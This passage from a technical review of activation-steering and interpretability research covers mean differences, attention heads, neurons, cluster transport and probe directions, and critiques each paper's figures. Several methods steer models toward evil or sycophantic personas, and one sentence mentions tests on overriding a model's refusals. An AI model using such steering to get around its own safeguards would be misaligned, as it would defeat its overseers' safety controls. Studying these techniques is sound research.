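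The way authors use individual words also matters. For each author, Hicke and Mimno averaged Flan-T5 XL's vectors for each word, which gives a centroid for, say, Hardy's use of "light". The model trained to name authors did better on those whose word centroids differed more from the average over all authors (a correlation of 0.57). The vectors came from the encoder's last four layers, so the result does not show how the signal develops with depth.

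### Where a model uses authorship

Probes show what information a researcher can read from a model's activations. Kulumba and colleagues also tested which layers their models rely on. They trained ModernBERT to give two passages from academic papers a high similarity score if the same people wrote them. For each reference passage, the correct match came from a different paper by the same authors, and the wrong one came from a paper by others in the same field, which limits how much the model can use subject matter to find the match.

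The researchers compared two ways of computing the score. One averages each passage's token vectors and takes the cosine between the two averages. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point the same way:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The other method finds the most similar token in the second passage for each token in the first, then adds up these best cosines:

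score = the sum over tokens i of the largest cos(hᵢ, kⱼ) over all tokens j

Here hᵢ and kⱼ are the token vectors of the two passages. Token-by-token comparison placed 48.5 percent of the correct matches among the top 20 results, while averaging placed only 12.1 percent there. Yet the probes for stylistic features gave almost identical results in both models and in an encoder not trained on authorship.

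To find the layers that matter, Kulumba and colleagues ran a model on the wrong passage, replaced its activations at one layer with those from the correct passage, and checked whether the final score then favoured the correct authors. With averaging, the swap worked in more than 75 percent of cases from layer 10 onward, but with token-by-token comparison it took until layer 16. They attribute the difference to training. Averaging a passage of m tokens gives each token the same 1/m share of every correction, so the model has to encode authorship in a form that survives averaging, and it does so early. Token-by-token comparison corrects only the best-matching tokens, and later layers can keep refining them.

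The exact layer numbers may not be reliable. If the swap covered all of a passage's activations, every later layer would compute exactly what it computes for the correct passage, and the score would recover fully at any layer. The swap must therefore have been partial, but this limit is missing from the description of the method. The comparison also used only 148 sets of passages. Still, the result is a useful warning that even one model with one set of training texts may have no fixed "authorship layer".

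### Three attention heads

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each bringing in different information from earlier tokens. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) traced six personas to just three heads in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and three in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The personas were evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and a chronically helpless "loser". Only some of these are styles in the ordinary sense, and none is an author's style.

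For each persona, the researchers had the model answer the same questions under system prompts that asked for the trait and under neutral ones. They averaged the activations over the answer tokens for each type of prompt, then subtracted the neutral average from the trait average. This gave a mean difference for the residual stream at every layer and for the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts.

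Izawa and colleagues then computed the cosine between the mean differences at different layers. In the residual stream, the direction changed slowly through the early layers, turned sharply after one attention part (at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama), and stayed nearly constant after that. To check that these layers matter, they steered the output of each attention and feed-forward part separately. Only steering the attention output at the identified layers had a large effect, except that hallucination in Qwen responded to steering at layer 19.

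The next step was to divide the attention output among its heads. The output is a sum, so its mean difference is also a sum of one vector per head:

Δ = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_H

Here Δᵢ is the mean difference in what head i adds to the residual stream. The researchers scored each head by

sᵢ = Δᵢ · Δ

A head scores high if its contribution is large and points the same way as the total. The scores of all heads add up to Δ · Δ = ‖Δ‖², the squared length of the mean difference, so each score is that head's share of it. A head whose contribution points the other way has a negative share. Heads 3, 5 and 28 of layer 20 ranked at the top for all six personas in Qwen, as did heads 24, 30 and 32 of layer 14 in Llama.

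Because this method uses only recorded activations, it doesn't show whether the heads cause the persona. To test this, Izawa and colleagues set the outputs of high-scoring heads in Qwen to zero, starting with layer 20 and then adding layers 15 and 19, while the system prompt still asked for the persona. The persona faded quickly, whereas removing random heads had no such effect. Coherence and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed stable.

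They then compared steering at the three heads with steering at other places. GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The comparison used the average trait score that each method could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above:

| Where the vector was added | Humorous, Qwen | "Loser", Llama | Hallucinating, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the feed-forward part | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 |
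| Residual stream after the attention part | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 |
| Three heads only | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 |

The researchers both strengthened and suppressed each of the six personas, giving 12 comparisons per model. Steering the three heads worked best in 11 of the comparisons in Qwen and 9 in Llama. The exceptions in Llama were all attempts to strengthen evil, sycophancy or hallucination, where steering the residual stream after attention worked better. For the personas closest to style, steering the heads always worked best, but the advantage ranged from a doubling for humour in Qwen to a few points for the "loser" in Llama.

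Izawa and colleagues attribute the advantage to noise in the residual stream, where a mean difference includes much that is unrelated to the persona. The experiment also showed that common tests for side effects can miss a loss of coherence. Steering the residual stream made answers incoherent at strengths that changed MMLU scores by at most half a percent for most personas.

The three units that the researchers call "Style Modulation Heads" may carry instructions about how to behave from the prompt into the answer, rather than control style specifically. The same heads ranked highest for humour and for hallucination, which concerns the truth of an answer more than its style. In every contrast, the system prompt asked for the persona in one set of answers and not in the other. A vector computed from an author's texts, with no such instruction in the prompt, might involve other heads.

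The number three is also specific to these models. Izawa and colleagues found similar heads spread over several layers in a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 30 billion.

### Neurons

A neuron in a language model is a single number inside the feed-forward part of a layer, computed from the token's vector. In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for neurons that respond to literary prose in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. The literary text was Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener*, and the comparison text was a GPT-4 imitation of the same length. Enkhbayar split both texts into 512-token chunks, averaged each neuron's activation over each chunk, and compared the averages for all 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers.

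Of these, 27,122 differed between the two texts at p < 0.05. If there were no real differences, about one neuron in 20, or 1,640 in total, would reach that level by chance. The two texts clearly affect the model differently, but a list that includes 83 percent of all neurons does not show where style is.

Such a high count is to be expected from the way a layer works. All neurons in a layer receive the same vector h, and each multiplies it by its own weights wᵢ. If the average vector differs between the two texts by Δμ, the average input to neuron i differs by about

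wᵢ · Δμ

This is zero only if the weights are exactly perpendicular to Δμ. Even a difference along a single direction in the residual stream therefore affects nearly every neuron to some degree. With enough text, a significance test will detect most of the resulting differences, however small.

Effect sizes are more informative than statistical significance. Enkhbayar used Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. With 156 chunks of Melville and 153 of the imitation, any |d| above about 0.22 is significant at p < 0.05. But if activations follow a bell curve, a neuron with d = 0.22 has an AUROC of only 0.56, where guessing would give 0.5.

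The paper gives conflicting figures for the strongest neurons. The abstract and a chart give a maximum |d| of 1.4, which would mean an AUROC of about 0.84, but the tables give 3.12, which would be almost perfect separation. The average is about 0.1 in the text and 0.45 in a table. An average of 0.1 is impossible if 83 percent of neurons exceed 0.22, so the tables fit that percentage better. They list 853 neurons with |d| above 1, spread fairly evenly over all eight layers.

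The statistical significance is also overstated. Neighbouring chunks overlap and all the literary ones come from one story, so they are not independent samples. A story of 14,000 words has roughly 19,000 tokens, enough for only about 50 chunks with the stated overlap of 128 tokens, so the actual overlap must have been much larger. Even a neuron that perfectly separates the literary chunks from the others could be responding to nineteenth-century English, to the difference between human and machine writing, or to a text the model has memorised. Memorisation is plausible because unsteered GPT-2, given the story's first words, continued almost as Melville did.

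Enkhbayar also switched off the most discriminating neurons while the model wrote, which should weaken literary style if those neurons produce it. Switching off one neuron in layer 21 lowered a style score by 13.4 percent, but switching off 10 raised it by 10.8 percent and 50 by 25.7 percent. Switching off neurons in two to four layers at once lowered the score every time, by 1.8 to 20.7 percent.

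The score is too crude to support Enkhbayar's conclusion that many of these neurons interfere with literary writing. It combines only the share of short words, sentence length and the number of commas, so a rambling text full of commas would score well. The test also used only three prompts, all from the story, and did not include randomly chosen neurons for comparison. The erratic results still show that a neuron's response to Melville poorly predicts the effect of switching it off.

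Some of the strongest neurons had recognisable functions. One group responded to short words such as "said" and "took", and another to commas and conjunctions between clauses. A writer's style combines many such habits, so it would involve a great many neurons even if each had a single clear function.

### Angle and length

An activation from any part of the model has a direction and a length, and an attribute could affect either. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this for sentiment, truthfulness and toxicity, but not writing style, in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each attribute, they trained one linear probe on the activation h, one on the normalised activation h/‖h‖, which always has length 1, and one on the length ‖h‖ alone.

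Probes on normalised activations did almost as well as probes on the original activations, while probes given only an activation's length did barely better than guessing. The first result is not very surprising, since normalising removes only one of the thousands of numbers that describe an activation. The second is stronger evidence that these attributes are encoded in an activation's direction.

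Steering by addition changes both the direction and the length of an activation, and the same steering strength λ can change some tokens' activations much more than others. Suppose a steering vector of length 10 is perpendicular to the activation. If the activation also has length 10, adding the vector turns the activation by 45 degrees and makes it 41 percent longer. An activation of length 100 turns by only about 6 degrees and barely grows.

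To control the two effects separately, Aparin and Gaintseva set the new activation to

h′ = β ‖h‖ (γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

Here s is the concept direction (a mean difference scaled to length 1), and v is the direction of the part of h perpendicular to s. γ sets the cosine between the new activation and s, and β sets the new activation's length relative to the old one. Some earlier methods kept the length unchanged (β = 1), on the theory that this protects text quality.

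For strong steering, it did the opposite. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8, and changed the effect on the target attribute by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that a fixed length leaves too little room for other information, and the formula supports this. At γ = 0.7, the part of the activation unrelated to the concept shrinks by 29 percent when β = 1 and by 14 percent when β = 1.2. Under plain addition, it does not shrink.

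Extra length did not help in every comparison. When the researchers added the same vector to every token, as most steering studies do, restoring the original length afterwards made little difference. Activation length is fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but differs widely between texts in Gemma models, so the longest activations weigh most in a Gemma centroid. Normalising each activation before averaging would give every text equal weight.

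## Class averages as steering targets

A class average can serve as a steering target in two ways. A researcher can add the shift from one class average to another to every activation, or move each activation toward the target average. Most steering studies use the shift. At full strength, both methods give the steered texts the same average activation, but they affect individual texts very differently.

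### Shift and pull

With μ₀ and μ₁ again as the centroids of the starting class and the target class, the two operations are

shift: h′ = h + (μ₁ − μ₀)

pull: h′ = (1 − r)h + rμ₁

The number r runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which puts the activation exactly on the target centroid.

Suppose that two informal texts have the activations (−1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and that formal texts average (2, 1). The informal centroid is (0, 0), so the shift adds (2, 1) to both texts and moves them to (1, 1.5) and (3, 0.5). The second text still differs from the first by (2, −1). A full pull moves both texts to (2, 1), which makes their activations identical. If one text was about a funeral and the other about a football match, the model can now recover the subject only from tokens that the researcher did not steer.

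A partial pull with r = 0.5 moves the texts to (0.5, 0.75) and (1.5, 0.25), half as far apart as before. A pull multiplies every difference between texts by 1 − r, whether the difference is in style, subject or anything else. Its advantage over a shift is that it moves each activation in proportion to its distance from the target, so an activation already at the target stays there. A shift pushes a text that is already formal past the formal average.

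### Why the shift disturbs activations least

In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) searched all affine maps for the one that gives the activations of one class the mean of another while changing them least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new activations. An affine map has the form h′ = Wh + b, where the matrix W can stretch, rotate or flatten the activations and the vector b moves them. In the shift, W is the identity matrix, and in the full pull, W is zero and b = μ₁. The best map is the shift by the mean difference Δμ.

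The proof takes only a few lines. Let d = h′ − h be the displacement of an activation. Because the class mean has to move from μ₀ to μ₁, the average displacement is Δμ for every permitted map. The average of a squared length equals the squared length of the average plus the spread around it:

average of ‖d‖² = ‖Δμ‖² + average of ‖d − Δμ‖²

The first term is the same for all maps. The second is zero only for the plain shift, which moves every activation by exactly Δμ. In the example, the shift moves both texts by a squared distance of 5. The full pull moves them by squared distances of 9.25 and 3.25, an average of 6.25. The extra 1.25 is the spread of the two texts around their centroid. Singh and colleagues use a longer proof with Lagrange multipliers. The shorter proof here does not assume that the map is affine, so it also shows that no curved map can do better.

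Once the means are equal, a linear probe trained to tell the shifted activations from those of the target class can do no better than a constant guess. This guarantee covers only the activations, not the text the model goes on to write. Squared distance gives every dimension the same weight, although later layers may react strongly to a small change in one dimension and hardly at all to a large change in another. The result holds only at strength λ = 1, since a shift of three times the mean difference overshoots the target mean. It also assumes that the researcher steers only activations of the starting class, while most studies add the vector to all activations.

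### Matching the spread

A shift leaves the within-class spread as it was. If informal texts vary more than formal ones, the shifted texts will still vary too much. Singh and colleagues therefore derived a second map, which gives the steered class both the mean and the covariance matrix of the target class while changing the activations as little as possible:

h′ = μ₁ + W(h − μ₀)

W = Σ₀^(−1/2) (Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₀^(−1/2)

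Here Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. In one dimension, W is the ratio of the target class's standard deviation to the source class's. If the standard deviation is 2 for informal texts and 1 for formal texts, an informal text 3 units above its class average ends up 1.5 units above the formal average. With equal covariances, the map reduces to the plain shift. The full pull is equivalent to assuming that the target class has no spread.

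The same formula appears in optimal transport, the study of how to turn one distribution into another while moving its points as little as possible. If both classes are normally distributed, the formula turns one into the other with the smallest average squared distance moved. Real activations may not be normally distributed, and then the formula is only certain to match the means and covariances.

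In the first experiment, Singh and colleagues tried to reduce gender bias in a classifier that reads a person's profession from the activations of a short biography. They steered the biographies of men toward those of women, then trained the classifier on the result. The table shows the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised a profession correctly, combined over 28 professions:

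| Source of activations | No steering | Mean matched | Mean and covariance matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 |

Matching both the means and the covariance reduced the gap most in all three models and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. In Llama 2, the plain shift barely reduced the gap, even though it is the optimal way to match means. After covariance matching, about 52 percent of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender label, the rate expected by chance in this dataset.

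The second experiment used tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, which makes it the closest of the three to writing style. The researchers varied how often tweets in African-American English were positive, so that a sentiment classifier could learn to rely on dialect. After they steered the Standard American tweets toward the other dialect, this imbalance no longer affected the classifier's bias. The plain shift worked about as well as covariance matching.

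Only the third experiment involved generated text. Singh and colleagues steered the final layer of GPT-2 Large away from toxicity at each token, but only when the activation was closer to the toxic centroid than to the non-toxic one. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they generated 25 continuations and recorded the score of the most toxic one. The average fell from 0.39 without steering to 0.33 with the plain shift and 0.29 with covariance matching. Perplexity, measured with a larger model, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 and 30.7 respectively, so covariance matching reduced toxicity more but made the text less natural. The best competing method, which requires additional training, reached a toxicity of 0.21 at a perplexity of 27.2. The researchers suspect that their maps worked less well because they estimated them from the last tokens of complete sentences but applied them at every token.

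Covariance matching also needs far more data than a mean difference. For activations of 4,096 numbers, a covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Singh and colleagues had a large dataset and still compressed the Llama 2 activations to 768 numbers. A few hundred texts by one author cannot produce an invertible matrix of the original size, so the formula would not work without simplifying assumptions.

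### Styles without an opposite

Both maps need a starting class. For styles without an opposite, Konen and colleagues used all the other styles in their dataset. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, subtracted the average activation of general text instead, taken from a sample of the kind of data on which the model was trained:

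v = μ(target) − μ(general text)

A class average needs a baseline subtracted from it because activations share a common offset from zero, whatever the text. Jorgensen and colleagues describe an activation as the sum of the wanted attribute, this offset and noise. Averaging over many texts removes most of the noise but leaves the offset, which can be large. Subtracting the average activation for general text removes the offset.

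They demonstrated this with fantasy, science fiction and sports stories. To interpret each vector, they listed the vocabulary items most similar to it at layer 29 of GPT-2 XL. Without centring, all three vectors had the same top five: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With centring, the fantasy list included "enchanted" and "magical", the science fiction list "interstellar" and "humankind", and the sports list "victorious" and "cheering".

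Jorgensen and colleagues cut stories in half and had GPT-2 Small write the next 80 tokens while they steered it toward a different genre. They then counted word stems that occurred in only one genre's dataset. In all three combinations they tried, steering made words from the target genre more common and words from the original genre less common. The test did not include uncentred vectors. Word counts also reflect subject matter as much as style, and they cannot show whether the stories still made sense. Subtracting general text does not prevent content leakage. In an example from Llama 2, a story about a boy kicking a football continued with him discovering "a magical fairy" in the garden.

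The clearest comparison of centred and uncentred vectors comes from tasks unrelated to style. The researchers averaged activations over examples of a simple task, such as naming a country's capital, and added the average to GPT-J's activations to make the model do the task without examples. Across six tasks, centring raised accuracy at layer 15 from 29.2 to 45.7 percent, mostly because of large gains on capitals and English-French translation. Centring did not help at every layer, and the size of the offset did not predict which layers would benefit.

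The common offset needs to be removed only for shifts. A pull moves activations toward the target class's location in activation space, which includes the offset. Pulling toward a centred vector would move activations into a region they normally never occupy.

### Classes with several centres

A single average describes a class badly if its texts form separate clusters. Suppose the starting class has two equally large clusters at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the target class has two at (0, 2) and (10, −2). Both classes average (5, 0), so the difference between their averages is zero and steering with it does nothing, although moving the first cluster up by 2 and the second down by 2 would reach the target. Surprise, which Diallo and colleagues could not increase, may be a class of this kind.

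Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, handle such cases by giving different activations different shifts. They divide each class into the same number of clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of several centres and recalculates the centres until they settle. Optimal transport then decides what share Pᵢⱼ of the starting class should go from its cluster i to cluster j of the target class, preferring short distances. With aᵢ and bⱼ for the centroids of the clusters, the steered activation is

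h′ = h + λ × the sum over i and j of gᵢⱼ(h) (bⱼ − aᵢ)

The weights gᵢⱼ(h) add up to 1. They are proportional to Pᵢⱼ and fall as the distance between h and aᵢ grows. In the example, an activation near (0, 0) moves mostly upward, one near (10, 0) moves mostly downward, and one halfway between them does not move. With one cluster per class, the formula reduces to the ordinary mean difference. The method does not need paired texts, because it clusters the two classes separately.

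To test it on toxicity, Abdullaev and colleagues steered one layer after another, recalculating the clusters each time from activations that they had already steered at earlier layers. They compared the method with Linear-AcT, an earlier technique that fits one affine map between the two classes. A language model judged the continuations of 1,000 prompts, with these percentages rated toxic:

| Model | No steering | One affine map | Matched clusters |
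|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 10.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 14.6 | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

The result for Llama is convincing, but the difference for Gemma is smaller than the variation between runs. The paper's claim that the method does not reduce general ability is slightly too generous. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose in all three models. In Llama it rose from 9.17 to 9.85, compared with 9.32 for the single map. MMLU scores fell by 0.9 to 2.3 percentage points.

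Abdullaev and colleagues also tested style in images. They steered the image generator FLUX.1 toward a "cyberpunk" or "sketch" style and asked 44 people to choose between pairs of images from the two methods. Participants thought the cluster method matched the sketch style better in 79 percent of comparisons and the cyberpunk style in 54 percent. They also preferred it for faithfulness to the caption, in 63 and 60 percent of comparisons respectively. But in the cyberpunk version of a man standing in front of horses, the horses turned into cars. The researchers count this as preserving the meaning because both are means of transport, but by the usual standards for writing style, it changes the content.

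In the main method, the clusters differ only in where their centres lie. Giving each cluster its own spread in every dimension did not improve results, possibly because there were too few examples to estimate that spread. The number of clusters had no predictable effect in tests on overriding a model's refusals, so it has to be tuned for each case.

### Regions with their own centre and spread

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a centroid as a destination. They do not start from labelled classes. Instead, they divide a model's entire activation space into 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, using 100 million activations from a large collection of texts. Each region has a centroid μₖ and ten directions along which its activations mainly vary, the columns of a matrix Wₖ. An activation in region k is then

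h ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

where the ten numbers in z give its position within the region. To steer, the researchers either pull the activation toward μₖ or add an offset along the local directions.

One region in a Llama model covers film and television genres. Steering toward its centroid makes words such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "romance" more likely, and its local directions distinguish fantasy from detective stories and television. Other regions are much narrower, such as one for the word "National". Broad themes, such as emotions, often span several neighbouring regions. Because regions mostly follow topics or individual words, formal writing about films and formal writing about medicine probably lie in different ones. If so, no single region would represent formality, and steering toward a region's centroid would change the subject as well as the tone.

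For the steering test, Shafran and colleagues chose 250 regions at random and had the model continue the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated how well each continuation expressed the region's theme and how fluent it was, both on a scale from 0 to 2. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either rating is low. In most settings, steering toward centroids scored higher than adding mean differences or features from sparse autoencoders. It roughly doubled the median score in a small Gemma model and raised it by about a third in Llama, except at an early layer. Prompting and a trained steering vector did better than all of these methods.

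The comparison is not exact, because the mean differences targeted concepts from a list of autoencoder features, not the themes of the regions. The test also hides the main drawback of a pull, which is that it erases content from the prompt, because a three-word prompt has almost no content to erase, unlike a user's question or a half-written story. Even with such short prompts, continuations in the Gemma model were less fluent with the pull (0.84 to 0.90) than with mean differences (1.00).

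Another experiment suggests that a full pull to the centroid can remove information the model uses, because some of that information lies in the activation's position relative to the centroid. Shafran and colleagues tried to isolate the part of an activation that the Gemma model uses to track the correct option in a multiple-choice question. They succeeded 80 percent of the time using both centroids and local directions, but only 39 percent using centroids alone. Centroids were sufficient for a city's country, continent or language.

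The researchers also tried adding the same centroids. On 100 regions in the Gemma model, the average score was 0.24 with the pull and 0.124 with addition. They conclude that centroids work better as locations than as directions. However, they seem to have added the centroids without first subtracting the average of general text. Given what Jorgensen and colleagues found about uncentred vectors, a low score for addition is to be expected. A comparison between the pull and a properly centred shift is still missing.

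### Following a classifier instead

K-Steering, the method that Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, developed for combining several attributes, uses no centroid. They train a small neural network to recognise K tones or styles from the last token's activation. While the model writes, they calculate how to change the current activation so that the network's scores for the wanted styles rise and those for the unwanted ones fall:

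h′ = h − λ∇L(h)

L(h) = average score of unwanted styles − average score of wanted styles

The gradient ∇L(h) points in the direction in which L increases fastest, so subtracting it lowers L. If the classifier were a linear probe, the gradient would be the same everywhere and the method would add a fixed vector. With a non-linear classifier, the direction depends on the activation, as it does in the cluster method. Unlike a pull, K-Steering has no target point. Each further step raises the classifier's score, so the researcher has to decide when to stop.

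The experiments come closer to writing style than most work on steering. Oozeer and colleagues created one set of questions that a model can answer in six tones, such as casual, cautious or empathetic, and another for ten styles of debate, such as arguing by analogy or from precedent. For comparison, they computed a mean difference for each style from 100 pairs of answers, and averaged these vectors to combine styles. For each method, they searched for the greatest steering strength at which GPT-4o-mini still rated the text as coherent.

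A separate classifier at the model's last layer measured the result. The table shows how much steering raised its average probability for the wanted tones:

| Tones wanted | Method | OLMo 2, 7B | Llama 3.2, 3B | Mistral, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Mean difference | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| One | K-Steering | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Two | Mean difference | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Two | K-Steering | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
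| Three | Mean difference | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Three | K-Steering | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

K-Steering did better than the mean difference in eight of the nine comparisons. The paper states that K-Steering did better in all nine, but its own figures show that the mean difference did better for two tones in Mistral. With three tones, both methods had little effect.

These scores come from activations, and a method that follows one classifier's gradient is likely to do well on another classifier of the same design. Oozeer and colleagues therefore had a language model score the text itself for 15 combinations of styles, chosen because the classifier had found the largest differences there. K-Steering scored higher on 10 of them, though on three of those by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers steered all layers at once and scored the text, each method won two of six comparisons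 and they tied on the other two. For removing a style, a variant of K-Steering worked better on six of the ten debate styles, but the mean difference worked better on five of the six tones and equally well on the sixth.

K-Steering also takes more computation, since it needs a new gradient for every activation at every step. Taking several small steps allowed a lower strength, but searching for the right combination of strength and number of steps took so much computation that the researchers tested only a few cases. For a single tone at one layer, the classifier scores are high enough to make K-Steering worth trying. The judge's ratings of the text are much weaker grounds for preferring it to a mean difference, which a researcher can compute once and reuse.

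## Whether the best classifier is the best steering direction

K-Steering uses a classifier to decide how to change an activation. Many researchers use a simpler version, in which they train a linear probe and add its weight vector to the activations. This works well only if the direction that best detects an attribute also changes it most. In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker tested whether this holds for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In almost every case, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was, but how much this mattered varied widely.

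### The Fisher discriminant

Nearest-centroid classification scores a text by its position along the mean difference and ignores how much the texts within each class vary. The Fisher discriminant, which dates from 1936, takes this variation into account:

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, averaged over the two classes. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, the formula divides each component of Δμ by the variance in that dimension. When both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

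Suppose that informal texts average (0, 0) and formal texts average (2, 1). In both classes, the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25, with no correlation between them. The mean difference is (2, 1), and the discriminant is

w = (2 / 4, 1 / 0.25) = (0.5, 4)

The discriminant is about 56 degrees from the mean difference. It relies mostly on the second number because the classes overlap less there. Their averages differ by two standard deviations in the second number and by one in the first.

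For normally distributed classes, the AUROC follows from the distance d between the two average scores, measured in standard deviations:

d = w · Δμ / √(wᵀΣw)

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The mean difference has d = 1.24 and an AUROC of about 0.81, while the discriminant has d = 2.24 and an AUROC of about 0.94.

For steering, the mean difference is better than the discriminant. The centroids are 2.24 apart, and a step of that length along the mean difference takes the average informal text exactly to the formal average. A step of the same length along the discriminant ends near (0.28, 2.22), which is still 2.11 away from the formal average. The first coordinate has barely changed, and the second is more than two standard deviations too high. The probe would still score this activation at 9, compared with 5 for the average formal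 text.

The discriminant's weights, which tell the classes apart, can be converted into the direction in which the class means differ. The conversion multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of all activations, computed over both classes together. In the example, with equally large classes, this turns (0.5, 4) into (4.5, 2.25), which points along the mean difference, (2, 1). Neuroscientists use the same conversion. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes*, for instance, uses it to show which areas of the cortex contribute to a speech decoder's output.

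*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes that the mean difference and the discriminant point in the same direction if both classes have the same spread, equal in all directions. When they differ, we should expect them to steer differently only if the model responds to the dimensions that the discriminant neglects. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, consider the ideal case, in which every positive text differs from its negative counterpart by the same vector. The mean difference then recovers this vector exactly, while a classifier may only approximate its direction. In practice, part of the mean difference may come from subject matter or some other accident of the dataset, and a direction that neglects this part could steer better. Only an experiment can show which direction steers better, because Singh and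 colleagues' least-disturbance proof covers activations and not text.

### Earlier comparisons

Two studies from 2023 found that the mean difference steers better than a trained probe. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) steered the attention heads of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model toward truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score combined truthfulness and informativeness, so that a model could not do well by refusing to answer. It rose from 30.5 percent without steering to 34.8 percent with the probe weights and 42.3 percent with the mean difference.

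The mean difference also changed the model's predictions on unrelated web text more than four times as much (0.27 against 0.06 on the measure explained below). Li and colleagues tuned the strength of each direction separately, so a stronger push along the probe weights would probably not have closed the gap. Still, the two results do not show which direction is better when both change predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

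Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that mean-difference directions steered Llama 2 models better than probe directions in seven of eight conditions, although both classified statements about equally well. The models labeled statements about Spanish words as true or false, and were steered to treat false statements as true and the reverse. A score of 0 means that steering had no effect, and 1 means that the model labeled a false statement "TRUE" as confidently as a true one. With directions computed from statements about cities, the mean difference scored 0.77 and the probe 0.13 in the 13-billion-parameter model. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55.

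Their explanation is similar to the worked example. When statements also vary in another attribute whose direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction, that attribute interferes with the truth score. Training a probe to classify better tilts it away from that attribute's direction, so it no longer points along the truth direction.

Marks and Tegmark scaled the vectors in a way that favoured the mean difference. They made each vector just long enough that adding it to the average false statement gave the same score, on that vector's own probe, as the average true statement. In the worked example, a step of 1.24 along the discriminant reaches the formal score, at (0.15, 1.23), while the step along the mean difference is 2.24. In general, the more a direction tilts away from the mean difference, the shorter its step. Some of the probe's weakness in these experiments could therefore come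 from its shorter vector.

### A family of directions at a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker improved on these comparisons by testing many directions between the discriminant and the mean difference, and by comparing them at the same side effect. Their directions are

w(η) = (Σ + ηI)⁻¹Δμ, scaled to length 1

where I is the identity matrix. Adding η to every variance makes the dimensions more alike. At η = 0 the formula gives the Fisher discriminant, and as η grows, the direction approaches the mean difference. To make values comparable between models, the researchers express η in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the worked example, τ is 2.125, and the family looks like this:

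| η | Angle to the mean difference | AUROC | End of a step of length 2.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant) | 56° | 0.94 | (0.28, 2.22) |
| τ | 26° | 0.87 | (1.37, 1.77) |
| 10τ | 4° | 0.82 | (1.93, 1.13) |
| Infinite (mean difference) | 0° | 0.81 | (2, 1) |

In a real model, η cannot be 0, because the researchers had fewer texts than dimensions, so Σ has no inverse. A very small η makes the formula solvable, but the direction then depends on dimensions in which the texts happened not to vary. The best probe therefore needs a moderate η.

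To measure the side effect, the researchers took 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia and compared the model's next-word probabilities with and without steering:

K = average over the sentences of Σᵥ p₀(v) log( p₀(v) / p(v) )

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary, where p₀ is the probability without steering and p is the probability with it. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if steering changes nothing. For each direction, the researchers tried six strengths and estimated the steering effect when K reached a fixed value. Otherwise, a direction could rank higher simply by disturbing the model more.

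The budget was small, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 depending on the model and attribute, which is roughly the effect of changing an even choice between two words to about 53 to 47. The mean difference in Li and colleagues' experiment had a side effect about a hundred times larger or more, though on a different model and text. Sadeghi and Becker's results therefore apply to gentle steering. When they calculated the effects at budgets from a quarter of the original to four times as large, the best steering direction always had an η of at least 3τ.

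### Results for truthfulness and sentiment

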